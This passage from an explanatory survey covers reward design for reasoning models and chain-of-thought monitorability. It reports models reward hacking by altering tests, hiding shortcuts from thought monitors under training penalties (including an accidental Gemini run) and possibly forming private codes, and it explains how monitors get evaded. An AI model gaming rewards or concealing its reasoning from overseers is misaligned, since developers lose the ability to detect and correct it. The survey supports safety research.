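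On Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a larger model from NVIDIA, RLP raised the average from 42.8% to 61.3%. Most of this gain disappeared after both versions received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which brought the version with RLP to 68.1% and the version without it to 65.3%. On the science tests with sampled answers, the version without RLP scored higher, 66.9% to 64.8%. Much of the initial gain therefore probably came from something that later training also teaches, such as the habit of reasoning before answering.

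Scores also depended on how long the thoughts could be. In tests on the smaller model, a limit of 64 tokens gave an average of 11.5%, far below the untrained model, while a limit of 2,048 gave 42.2%. Doubling that to 4,096 added almost nothing.

### Replacing the answer checker

VeriFree applies the idea to questions with short answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, start from ordinary outcome reward. If only one string counts as correct, the average reward after thoughts $z$ is simply the probability that the model writes that string:

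$$V_\theta(z)=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z)$$

VeriFree uses this probability as the reward. The average update is the same as with an answer checker, but less noisy. After thought A, a checker would return 1 in 40% of attempts and 0 in the rest, whereas VeriFree returns 0.4 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the update is never higher than with sampled answers. The baseline for each thought is the average reward of the others in its group:

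$$A_i=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z_i)-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\pi_\theta(a^*\mid q,z_j)$$

With A and B as the group, the advantages are +0.35 and −0.35.

VeriFree also weights the fine-tuning term by the same probability, while the lower bound gives it a fixed weight of 1. Suppose the model works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 58 = 398. With a fixed weight, the fine-tuning term trains it to answer 408 after those thoughts, and so to disregard its own working. VeriFree's weight is close to zero because 408 is improbable after 398. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that a fixed weight encourages poor reasoning.

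They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checked each answer against the known one. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers fourteen subject areas:

| Model size | Before | Checker model | VeriFree |
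|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

VeriFree matched the checker without running a second model. Its small leads are harder to interpret because the reward it was compared against also penalized bad formatting and answers of the wrong length.

The assumption that only one string is correct often fails. If the stored answer is 8/5, thoughts that lead to 1.6 receive little reward. Giving VeriFree several equivalent answers for each mathematics problem improved its results slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) instead lets the model write its own answer, then measures how probable the known answer is given the model's answer. An answer of 1.6 can then receive partial or nearly full credit.

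### Long answers and policy collapse

The probability of a whole answer shrinks rapidly with length. If a model gives each of 400 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $5\times10^{-19}$. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of combining the token probabilities $c_1,\dots,c_T$ into one reward, and proposes new ones under the name Native Reasoning Training (NRT).

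NRT's baseline $R_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the reward for an empty thought. Anything that does worse counts as zero:

$$R'_k=\max(0,\;R_k-R_{\mathrm{base}})$$

GRPO's usual formula then turns these rewards into advantages. Because the rewards are cut off at zero, this baseline doesn't cancel out as RLP's does. If every thought in a group is worse than no thought at all, all the advantages are zero and no thought is reinforced. But if only one thought in a group of eight beats the baseline, even slightly, GRPO's scaling gives it an advantage of +2.65.

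The team trained three base models on 200,000 general questions and requests, with known answers that averaged 416 tokens. The table gives average scores over nine tests. The weights $w_i$ in the last row are $-\log c_i$ for the empty thought, so they are largest for the tokens that are hardest to predict without thinking.

| Training | Reward | Llama 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
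| Imitating the answers | – | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Log-probability | $\sum\log c_i$ | 34.1 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | $\prod c_i$ | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| Arithmetic mean (RLPR) | $\frac1T\sum c_i$ | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Geometric mean (NRT) | $(\prod c_i)^{1/T}$ | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| Weighted sum (NRT) | $\sum w_i c_i$ | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

For the two Llama models, these reported averages are about two points higher than the plain means of the nine listed scores, but the ranking is the same. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest gain was on GSM8K, where the weighted sum scored 76.0% and imitation scored 29.0%.

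RLPR, an earlier method that uses the arithmetic mean, led to what Wang and colleagues call policy collapse. Both Llama models trained with it quickly began producing short, repetitive thoughts, which a judge model rated poorly. This probably happened because most tokens in a long answer are easy to predict, and they outweigh the hard ones in an arithmetic mean.

For example, an answer might have ten tokens, one of which is a number the model has to calculate. After a trivial thought, the model gives that number a probability of 0.05 and each of the other nine tokens 0.99. A useful thought raises the number's probability to 0.50 but disturbs the flow of the text, so the other nine fall to 0.93. The arithmetic mean is 0.896 for the trivial thought and 0.887 for the useful one, so training favours the trivial thought. The geometric mean is 0.73 for the trivial thought and 0.87 for the useful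 one, because one low probability lowers the whole product. The weighted sum separates them further, at 0.24 for the trivial thought and 1.58 for the useful one.

With the new rewards, thoughts stayed long and varied, and the judge's ratings held steady or improved. Wang and colleagues attribute the better scores to thoughts that resolve the model's uncertainty. Their measurements support this for the weighted sums, one of which made the hardest tokens up to 15% more probable than imitation did. The geometric mean made these tokens almost no more probable than imitation did, yet it scored nearly as well on the tests, so something else must contribute to its gains.

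Direct Reasoning Optimization also concentrates on the informative parts of an answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as giving more weight to answer tokens whose probability varies a lot from one sampled thought to another. It would therefore give little weight to the nine easy tokens in the example.

### Checkable and uncheckable tasks

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two kinds of task. Answers to the mathematics problems in MATH are short and a program can check them. NuminaProof consists of proofs, which a program can't easily check. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Lower perplexity means that the model finds the known answers easier to predict, and the last column is the average length of the thoughts in tokens:

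| Training | MATH, most likely answer | MATH, sampled answer | MATH perplexity | Proof perplexity | Proof thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Answers checked | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
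| Imitating answers, no thoughts | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

On MATH, every reward did about as well as checking answers when the model gave its most likely answer, but the log-probability reward did worse when the model sampled its answer at random from its probabilities. The log-probability reward heavily penalizes giving the right answer a very low probability. Raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log-probability reward, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, but adds only 0.009 to the probability reward. The model therefore spreads probability over more answers, which improves perplexity but makes a random sample more likely to be wrong. Log-probability can also supplement a checker. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses it to give a graded score where the checker returns only right or wrong.

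On the proofs, the model learned nothing from the probability reward. At the starting perplexity of 3.62, a 100-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-56}$, so the rewards and updates were practically zero. The log-probability reward worked, but only as well as imitation, and the thoughts shrank to nine tokens, including formatting. The five tokens in the last row are all formatting. The model had in effect stopped thinking, which left only the gradient's second term, supervised fine-tuning.

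This is partly due to the starting model, whose longer thoughts tended to come with a lower log-probability for the known answer, so the reward favoured short thoughts from the outset. On mathematics, the thoughts also shortened at first under log-probability rewards, but their length recovered as training went on, which never happened on proofs.

Attempts to keep the thoughts long didn't improve performance. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty on short thoughts both preserved length but made performance worse. Fine-tuning the model first to write proofs after thoughts also kept the length stable, but the final results only matched imitation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model may have enough time to reason internally while it writes a long answer. A proof also contains much of its own working, which leaves less for separate thoughts to add. Longer training might change the outcome,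 since JEPO, a related method based on the lower bound, was trained about ten times as long and eventually did better than imitation on long answers.

Models trained with NRT kept writing long thoughts even though the known answers were long. NRT's cut-off at zero may have helped, because it removes the incentive to pick the shortest of several harmful thoughts. But the cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues added it to their version of RLPR and the thoughts still collapsed. The two studies also measured success differently. NRT's gains are in test scores, many on questions with short answers, so they don't contradict the finding that thoughts failed to make long proofs easier to predict.

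### A thought that only states the answer

Suppose the model's only thought is "The answer is 408." The model then gives 408 a probability close to 1, so the thought earns almost the full reward under every formula above. A complete and correct calculation can't earn more, and 350 + 58 = 408 earns just as much, as it does with outcome reward. These rewards measure how much a thought helps predict the answer, not whether the thought is correct.

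A model can't collect this reward at will, because it writes its thoughts before the software adds the known answer. If it would answer correctly only 10% of the time without working, a thought that just states an answer will also be right only about 10% of the time. The other 90% of its guesses make 408 very improbable, with a probability of, say, 0.001. Under the probability reward, guessing then earns about 0.1 on average, the same as an empty thought. Under the log-probability reward, it earns about −6.2, much worse than the −2.3 for an empty thought. Working the answer out earns more than guessing if it leads to 408 more often. This is the same indirect incentive that answer checking provides, and it disappears when the model already knows the answer.

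Letting the model see the answer first would remove this protection. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models shown the answer tend to state it early and then write reasoning that leads to it. Other models trained to imitate these thoughts learned the same habit. In one comparison on MATH500, a model trained this way stated the right answer in the first fifth of its thoughts 48.7% of the time, while a model trained on thoughts written without seeing the answer did so 36.5% of the time. The first model also wrote more and scored worse.

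A thought can also be useful without reflecting how the model reached its answer. If adding a thought makes the answer more likely, the text affected the model's prediction, which is some evidence that the model uses what it writes. But the whole effect may come from the last few words. A chain that gives an absurd reason and ends in "so 408" earns the same reward as one that gives the real reason. Zelikman and colleagues warn that nobody can know whether the thoughts represent the model's internal processing, and that their method has no safeguard against biased reasoning that happens to be useful.

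A penalty for giving the answer away is hard to apply to thoughts, because sound working is supposed to end in the answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them, and penalises a rewrite that suddenly makes the answer easy to predict. That is reasonable for a question, which shouldn't contain its own answer. Applied to thoughts, the same penalty would fall on "340 + 68 = 408" as well as on a bare "408".

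## When pressure on the thoughts hides what the model does

Penalties on thoughts have a more serious side effect when the thoughts describe something the developer wants to prevent. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program but instead alters the tests so that the broken program passes. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. If the model's thoughts mention the shortcut, a monitor that reads them can catch it, and a developer may be tempted to subtract reward whenever that happens. The model can then recover the lost reward either by repairing the program properly or by continuing to alter the tests without mentioning it.

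### Why silence can earn more

Let an attempt without a shortcut succeed with probability $p$, and let the shortcut raise that probability by $g$. The monitor detects a shortcut with probability $d_{\mathrm{open}}$ if the thoughts mention it and $d_{\mathrm{silent}}$ if they don't, and each detection costs $\beta$. The average rewards are

$$R_{\mathrm{none}}=p,\qquad R_{\mathrm{open}}=p+g-\beta d_{\mathrm{open}},\qquad R_{\mathrm{silent}}=p+g-\beta d_{\mathrm{silent}}$$

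Take $p=0.5$, $g=0.3$ and $\beta=0.5$, with detection rates of 90% for open shortcuts and 20% for silent ones. Doing the task properly earns 0.50, an open shortcut 0.35 and a silent shortcut 0.70. The penalty deters open shortcuts but leaves silent ones as the best choice.

A larger penalty could fix this in principle. Proper work earns the most reward once $\beta$ exceeds $g/d_{\mathrm{silent}}$, which is 1.5 here, or three times the original penalty. But monitors also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly flags 5% of proper attempts, $\beta$ has to exceed 2, and at that level false alarms reduce the reward for proper attempts by an average of 0.1 points.

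According to the formulas, silence is more likely when the shortcut gains a lot of reward and the monitor depends heavily on the thoughts to detect it. The model must also be able to take the shortcut without writing about it, since otherwise silence would reduce $g$. It must already do so occasionally, so that training can reinforce these silent shortcuts, but it doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone.

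When the monitor reads only the finished work, $d_{\mathrm{open}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{silent}}$ are equal, so the model gains nothing directly by leaving the shortcut out of its thoughts. The monitor will probably miss more shortcuts, and the model can still learn to hide the shortcut in its finished work, but the thoughts remain usable as evidence.

### The Gemini training run

Google observed this effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written thoughts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google analysed it to estimate the effects of training on thoughts.

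| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the thoughts | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the thoughts did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

A developer who looked only at the thoughts would have seen a large improvement. The solutions showed that the model was taking more shortcuts.

The figures measure different things, but a rough calculation can relate them. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as their signs, from 100 to 126, the number the model mentioned in its thoughts would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46. That 10% fall in mentioned shortcuts is too small to explain the 61% fall in hacking-related words. The model may also have said less about the shortcuts it did mention, or written less about shortcuts it considered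 and then rejected. Either way, nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts were still visible in the thoughts at the end, so the penalty made the thoughts much less reliable as evidence but not useless.

A mismatch between a model's thoughts and its behaviour does not prove that anyone penalised the thoughts, because models also leave things out without such a penalty. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that reasoning models often used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their thoughts.

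Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which Google had removed the thoughts from view. This is better evidence that the penalty was responsible, because it makes it unlikely that mentions simply fade as training goes on. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts, since outcome reward alone can teach a model to take them. Each side also had only one small run, so the size of the effect may be different in a large model trained for longer.

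Earlier work found an effect in the same direction. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising bad thoughts did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent.

### Shortcuts that need no working out

A model can leave out a thought with little effect on its performance if it doesn't need the thought to complete the task. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, discusses an experiment in which two Gemini models had to answer difficult science questions while disguising from a monitor which subject they were reasoning about. Neither could evade the monitor without becoming significantly less accurate.

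The models in that experiment were following an instruction, and training might have made them better at the disguise. Still, the result suggests that thoughts are better evidence of misbehaviour that requires a lot of reasoning, such as a plan with many steps, than of a shortcut the model can take in one step.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, makes a related distinction in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). A model may write something down because it needs to, or only because it tends to. Redwood expects training against thoughts mostly to weaken the tendency. This would remove remarks the model doesn't need to make, which often include admissions. The model would not necessarily become better at complex reasoning without writing it down.

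### How far models can control their thoughts

A model could also hide its behaviour deliberately, if it knew that someone was reading its thoughts and could choose what to write in them. In 2026, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, working with OpenAI, measured how well models can choose what to write in their thoughts in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*. Each of their more than 13,000 tasks combined a problem from an existing test of science, general knowledge or programming with an instruction about the thoughts, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. A model's controllability is the share of its responses in which the thoughts follow the instruction.

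OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports low controllability, with scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for the frontier models among the 13 tested. The models had usually understood the instruction. Many wrote in their thoughts that they were breaking it, but kept breaking it. They followed instructions about their answers far more reliably.

Training and computation affected controllability in different directions:

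- Larger models had more control than smaller ones in two families of open models, though the difference tapered off at the largest sizes.
- Models had less control when they thought for longer.
- Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to less than a tenth of its starting value.
- Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

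The researchers also used software to search for prompts that would raise the scores. It found some, but they worked poorly on new types of instruction.

OpenAI concludes that deliberate control is unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at present, but says it does not know why control is so low or whether it will stay low. As OpenAI acknowledges, the test has a large limitation because it measures whether a model can follow a user's instruction, whereas the worrying case is a model with its own reason to evade a monitor.

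Low controllability also offers little protection against a penalty in training. An instruction requires the model to change its thoughts immediately, with its parameters fixed, whereas a penalty changes the parameters over many updates by reinforcing omissions that occurred by chance. A model could therefore score near zero on the controllability test and still stop making open admissions during training. OpenAI also accepts this, and lists direct optimisation pressure on the thoughts as a separate way monitorability can decline.

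The results may not hold for every developer's models. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its thoughts better than any of the models current in autumn 2026, though the test for this did not exist when Google released it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, also scored higher than its successors. In a discussion of the results, a member of the Chen et al. team hypothesized that the newer models scored lower because they had more reinforcement learning, and that the older model may have scored higher because of pressure on its thoughts. The first hypothesis fits the OLMo result. The second is harder to assess because Anthropic has disclosed that some of its newer models also had pressure on their thoughts.

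### Pressure from training the answer

Keeping the thoughts out of the reward does not fully protect them from training pressure. *Thinking LLMs* showed that training a model with a judge that reads only its answers can improve the thoughts that come before them. This kind of training can also remove information from the thoughts.

Suppose a judge reads only the answer and subtracts 1 from the reward if the answer admits to a shortcut. Suppose also that the model's answer admits to the shortcut 60% of the time when its thoughts mention it, and 10% of the time when they don't. If the responses are otherwise equally good, those whose thoughts mention the shortcut earn 0.5 less on average. Training therefore makes such thoughts less likely, even though the judge never reads them.

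*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small language models in toy environments, reports that when reinforcement learning penalised a property of the output, that property also became rarer in the thoughts, even where it was relevant to the task. In one case, the penalty applied when the output mentioned a certain form of cheating, and the thoughts stopped mentioning it too. The researchers suspect that a monitor that reads only outputs would have the same effect in more realistic settings, but their experiments do not test this.

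A developer could weaken the effect by including the penalty only in the advantage for answer tokens. Training would then no longer penalize thoughts for the answers they lead to. But the same network generates both, so an update that makes an admission less likely in the answer may also make it less likely in the thoughts.

The spillover is probably greater when a model treats its thoughts and its answer as similar kinds of text. Redwood Research thinks this applies to Anthropic's models, which sometimes reason in the output, as Qwen3-8B did after training in no-thinking mode. Redwood currently guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that spillover contributes more to this than any accidental training on thoughts. As an outside group, Redwood has not measured the two causes separately.

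A KL penalty can also put pressure on the thoughts, because it applies to every token. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained models in a programming environment with known flaws and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to do so anyway. The thoughts faithfully reflected the hacking in the run without a KL penalty, but did not match what the model did in the run with one.

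One possible explanation is that the KL penalty discourages the model from writing that it will exploit a flaw, because the earlier model would rarely have written this when given the same request. But a hack that does not follow from the preceding thoughts is also improbable under the earlier model, so the penalty could favour either stating the plan or omitting it, depending on which response is more probable under that model. Two runs are too few to tell whether the effect is general, but they show that a penalty which does not assess hacking may still affect whether the model discloses it in its thoughts.

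Length penalties can have a similar effect because they remove passing mentions of an influence, among other things. Fine-tuning data can also have this effect. Redwood Research notes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of earlier ones. If an earlier model had learned to leave things out of its thoughts, a later one could inherit the habit even if its own training included no penalty.

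### What the laboratories do, and where they slipped

OpenAI has the clearest public commitment. It says it does not apply optimisation pressure directly to the thoughts of its frontier reasoning models. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) are due to cover controllability as well as monitorability. OpenAI has also released many of its monitorability tests for other developers and added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5, to their existing cards. Google does not penalise what its models write in their thoughts, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why.

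Anthropic's practice has been less consistent. Redwood Research says Claude Opus 4's thoughts were exposed to such training because Anthropic was unclear about whether avoiding it was a priority. It adds that protecting the thoughts was not a top priority because Anthropic's risk assessments currently rely little on being able to read them.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that the part of training that assigns rewards could sometimes read the thoughts when it was not supposed to:

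| Model | Disclosed cause | Training affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A separate technical error | About 8% of episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Graders had access to the thoughts | 1.5% of responses |

The larger Anthropic error went unnoticed through several models, though it would have been easy to find. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 are clean is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. This check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error, since 100 examples would include a faulty one at most 1% of the time. Redwood also proposes a test that would catch both errors, in which software changes only the thoughts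 in a response and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

OpenAI found its error by building an automatic detector and running it on past training. OpenAI then looked for damage, and Redwood Research reviewed the evidence before publication. OpenAI compared graders that could read the thoughts with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders without access did when given slightly different prompts. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

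Redwood's reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal of its own in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader gave lower scores only to those. They would make up 1.5 of every 100,000 responses (the review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is an arithmetic mistake). Neither of OpenAI's tests could detect a difference that small, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal.

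Whether the model would learn this depends on how much it is trained. The reviewer argues that reinforcement learning at a frontier laboratory is so extensive that even a tiny fraction of it could exceed the training in most published experiments on the subject. The corrected figure makes that fraction ten times smaller, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. OpenAI ran experiments in which pressure on the thoughts did not change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. But they measured properties such as how confident the thoughts sounded, and a model might stop making rare admissions before its general tone changes.

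The reviewer puts the chance that the error suppressed mentions of harmful goals, or something similarly worrying, at perhaps 3%. Even then, a harmful action that the model had to plan would probably still show up in its thoughts. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had such a goal.

### Whether to keep thoughts out of the reward

The case for keeping thoughts out of the reward is that they are useful as evidence only while the model gains nothing by changing them. A monitor's verdicts are therefore more informative if training never uses them. If training does use them, a fall in the number of flagged thoughts can mean that the model is behaving better or that it is disclosing less, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay on OpenAI's earlier result, takes the strictest position on keeping thoughts out of the reward.

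Other researchers have used more cautious wording. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes an industry-wide worry that monitorability may be fragile to changes in training methods, data and scale. In a joint 2025 paper, researchers from several laboratories and institutes asked developers to consider the effect on monitorability when deciding how to train a model. That advice allows some training on thoughts if the developer measures its effects.

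There are good reasons to leave room for some rewards on a model's thoughts. Redwood Research points out that banning such rewards would not be enough to keep thoughts monitorable, because spillover from outputs and inheritance from earlier models may do more damage than a small amount of accidental grading. Redwood therefore thinks activists and company staff should not focus too much on a ban. Many of the constraints described earlier also have clear benefits. DeepSeek's language reward made thoughts easier to read, and VERITAS made a search agent use its evidence better.

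Some of these constraints are more likely than others to teach a model to hide its shortcuts. The risk arises when a response gets a lower reward because its thoughts truthfully mention a shortcut. A reward for keeping to one language gives the same score whether thoughts in that language mention the shortcut or omit it, so it creates no direct incentive to hide anything. A judge that scores the general quality of reasoning is riskier, since it may treat "I will alter the tests" as bad reasoning and give a higher score to thoughts that leave it out. A corrector that replaces the model's thoughts with those of a good player could have the same effect, because a good player would have no shortcut to admit. The studies of judges and correctors described earlier mostly measured accuracy and the quality of the thoughts, so they would not have detected a drop in disclosure.

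A reward for disclosure, such as a higher score for thoughts that reveal the coming output, can also work against the effect of a penalty.

The risk depends on how heavily a developer relies on reading the model's thoughts. In its system card for Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI treats the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm in a large public release and says "There is no substitute for this." It values monitoring mainly for making misbehaviour more visible. The September 2026 article praises OpenAI's statements but argues that they play down how much monitorability the newer models have already lost.

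If the main purpose of monitoring is to make misbehaviour visible, a penalty that hides misbehaviour defeats that purpose. Developers who put pressure on a model's thoughts therefore need a way to measure its behaviour without reading those thoughts. Google had such a measure, based on features of the model's solutions.

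## Rewarding thoughts that reveal the coming output

Penalising thoughts that mention a shortcut can teach a model to stop mentioning it. A reward can instead favour thoughts that let a reader predict what the model is about to do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose such a reward that uses only the model's own probabilities and needs no answer key, labels or monitor during training.

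### Rewarding a monitor's accuracy

A more direct method rewards the model whenever a monitor that reads its thoughts judges its output correctly. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a response +1 if the monitor's verdict on some property, such as cheating, matches the truth, and −1 otherwise. A model that cheats and admits it earns +1, as does an honest model whose thoughts look honest. The reward therefore penalizes hiding cheating but does not discourage cheating itself.

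Trainers need to know the truth about every response and must choose the property in advance. A model that has learned to admit altering tests may still not admit leaking a password. Results so far are also mixed. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues tried rewarding monitor accuracy in *Reasoning under pressure* (2025). Anwar and colleagues describe their gains as limited and inconsistent, perhaps because a right-or-wrong verdict gives a model little guidance on how to change its thoughts.

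Hase and Potts (2026) had more success with a related reward in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's thoughts and predicts what it would have answered without the cue. The simulator can do this reliably only if the thoughts make clear whether the cue mattered. When the thoughts mislead the simulator, the first model rewrites them to state the cue's influence and then trains on the new version. Adding these rewrites was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

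On logic questions, this raised a monitor's score by 35 points out of 100. The score combines the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches with the share of uninfluenced ones that it passes. But the improvement did not extend to cues against an answer rather than for it. The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points when it predicted answers to more general variations on a question. Training a model to disclose one kind of influence evidently does not ensure that it discloses others.

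### Information about the output

The label-free reward avoids choosing a property by asking how well the thoughts predict the output as a whole. The measure is conditional mutual information. With $X$ for the prompt, $Z$ for the thoughts and $O$ for the output, it is

$$I(O;Z\mid X)=H(O\mid X)-H(O\mid X,Z)$$

The first term is a reader's uncertainty about the output given only the prompt, and the second is the uncertainty left after the reader also sees the thoughts. The difference is zero if the thoughts add no information about the output.

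To estimate it, the software takes the group of $n$ responses that GRPO samples anyway and computes how probable each output is after its own thoughts and after everyone else's:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

Suppose a group has two responses, each with an output of one token. If the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own thoughts and 0.2 after the other response's thoughts, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.5)\approx0.47$. If the two probabilities are swapped, the reward is −0.92. If the thoughts make no difference to the probability, the reward is 0. With two responses, the reward cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

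The formula resembles the reward for making a known answer more likely, but here the output is whatever the model wrote. When asked for 17 × 24, a model that calculates 350 + 68 and answers 418 can get as much reward as one that calculates 340 + 68 and answers 408. The reward also depends on the outputs varying. If the model is almost certain to answer 408 whatever it thinks first, every reward is close to zero, even when the arithmetic is correct.

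### First use: a counterweight to a monitor

In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues used this measure as a regulariser alongside two other rewards, one for completing the task and one for passing a monitor that read the thoughts. They tested it on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered hard mathematics questions, and the checker accepted any negative number as correct.

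With only the task reward, the model learned to write plausible working and then give a negative answer, so the monitor's accuracy fell even though nobody had penalised the thoughts. Adding the reward for passing the monitor made concealment worse. When the mutual-information reward was also added, cheating never became established in the mathematics task, and the model gradually unlearned it in a programming task. In a third task, translating theorems into a formal language, cheating became less common but did not disappear.

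In these experiments, a judge model rated how completely the thoughts accounted for the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. In the mathematics task, the reward for passing the monitor raised this rating from 2.1 to 3.3, even though the monitor's accuracy fell. Thoughts can therefore look more complete while becoming more misleading, which makes this rating alone an unreliable measure of success.

Because the score depends on the model's own probabilities, the reward also treats thoughts that only the model can interpret as informative. The team tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. Without the mutual-information reward, the model left steps out. The results varied across five training runs with the reward. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it compromised,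 sometimes writing mistakes that it then ignored when giving the answer. In the last, it wrote thoughts the monitor could not follow, which had the highest mutual information of all, though the model then solved few equations. The monitor in that run had instructions to tolerate missing steps, so leaving them out no longer convinced it that the model would fail.

### Making a private code costly

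*Monitorability Is Trainable* trains on the measure in a separate stage, with no reward for the task or from a monitor. It changes the method in two ways.

The first concentrates training on the least informative thoughts. The software caps rewards at the 75th percentile of each group, then computes advantages as usual. Responses in the top quarter all count the same, so the model gains nothing by making its clearest thoughts clearer. Doing so could raise the average without improving the worst thoughts, where a monitor is most likely to miss something.

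The second change limits how far training can alter what a given thought leads to. For thoughts $z$, the chi-squared divergence between the new model and the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is

$$\chi^2(z)=\sum_{o}\frac{\big(\pi_\theta(o\mid x,z)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid x,z)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid x,z)}$$

Training is designed to keep the average of this quantity below a limit $\epsilon$, set between 0.2 and 1 in the experiments. When the average exceeds $\epsilon$, the software gives the constraint more weight relative to the reward.

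This limit penalises the kind of change a model would need to make to develop a private code. Suppose a model begins some thoughts with "First" and others with "Let's", and cheats half the time after either word. It could make its thoughts informative by cheating mostly after "First", but a monitor would learn nothing because the word looks harmless. Raising the chance of cheating from 50% to 90% after "First", and lowering it from 50% to 10% after "Let's", gives a divergence of 0.64 in each case, which exceeds a budget of 0.4. If thoughts that begin with "First" had led to cheating only 1% of the time, raising that to 50% would give a divergence of about 24. The more common KL divergence would be only 1.6 for the same change.

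The limit restricts private codes but does not rule them out. The 90% code would fit within a budget of 1, and a weaker code that moved the chances from 50% to 80% or 20% would use only 0.36. The limit also preserves whatever meanings the thoughts had at the start, so innocent-looking thoughts that already led to cheating may go on doing so. In that case, the improvement has to come from writing different thoughts.

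### Repairing thoughts after compression

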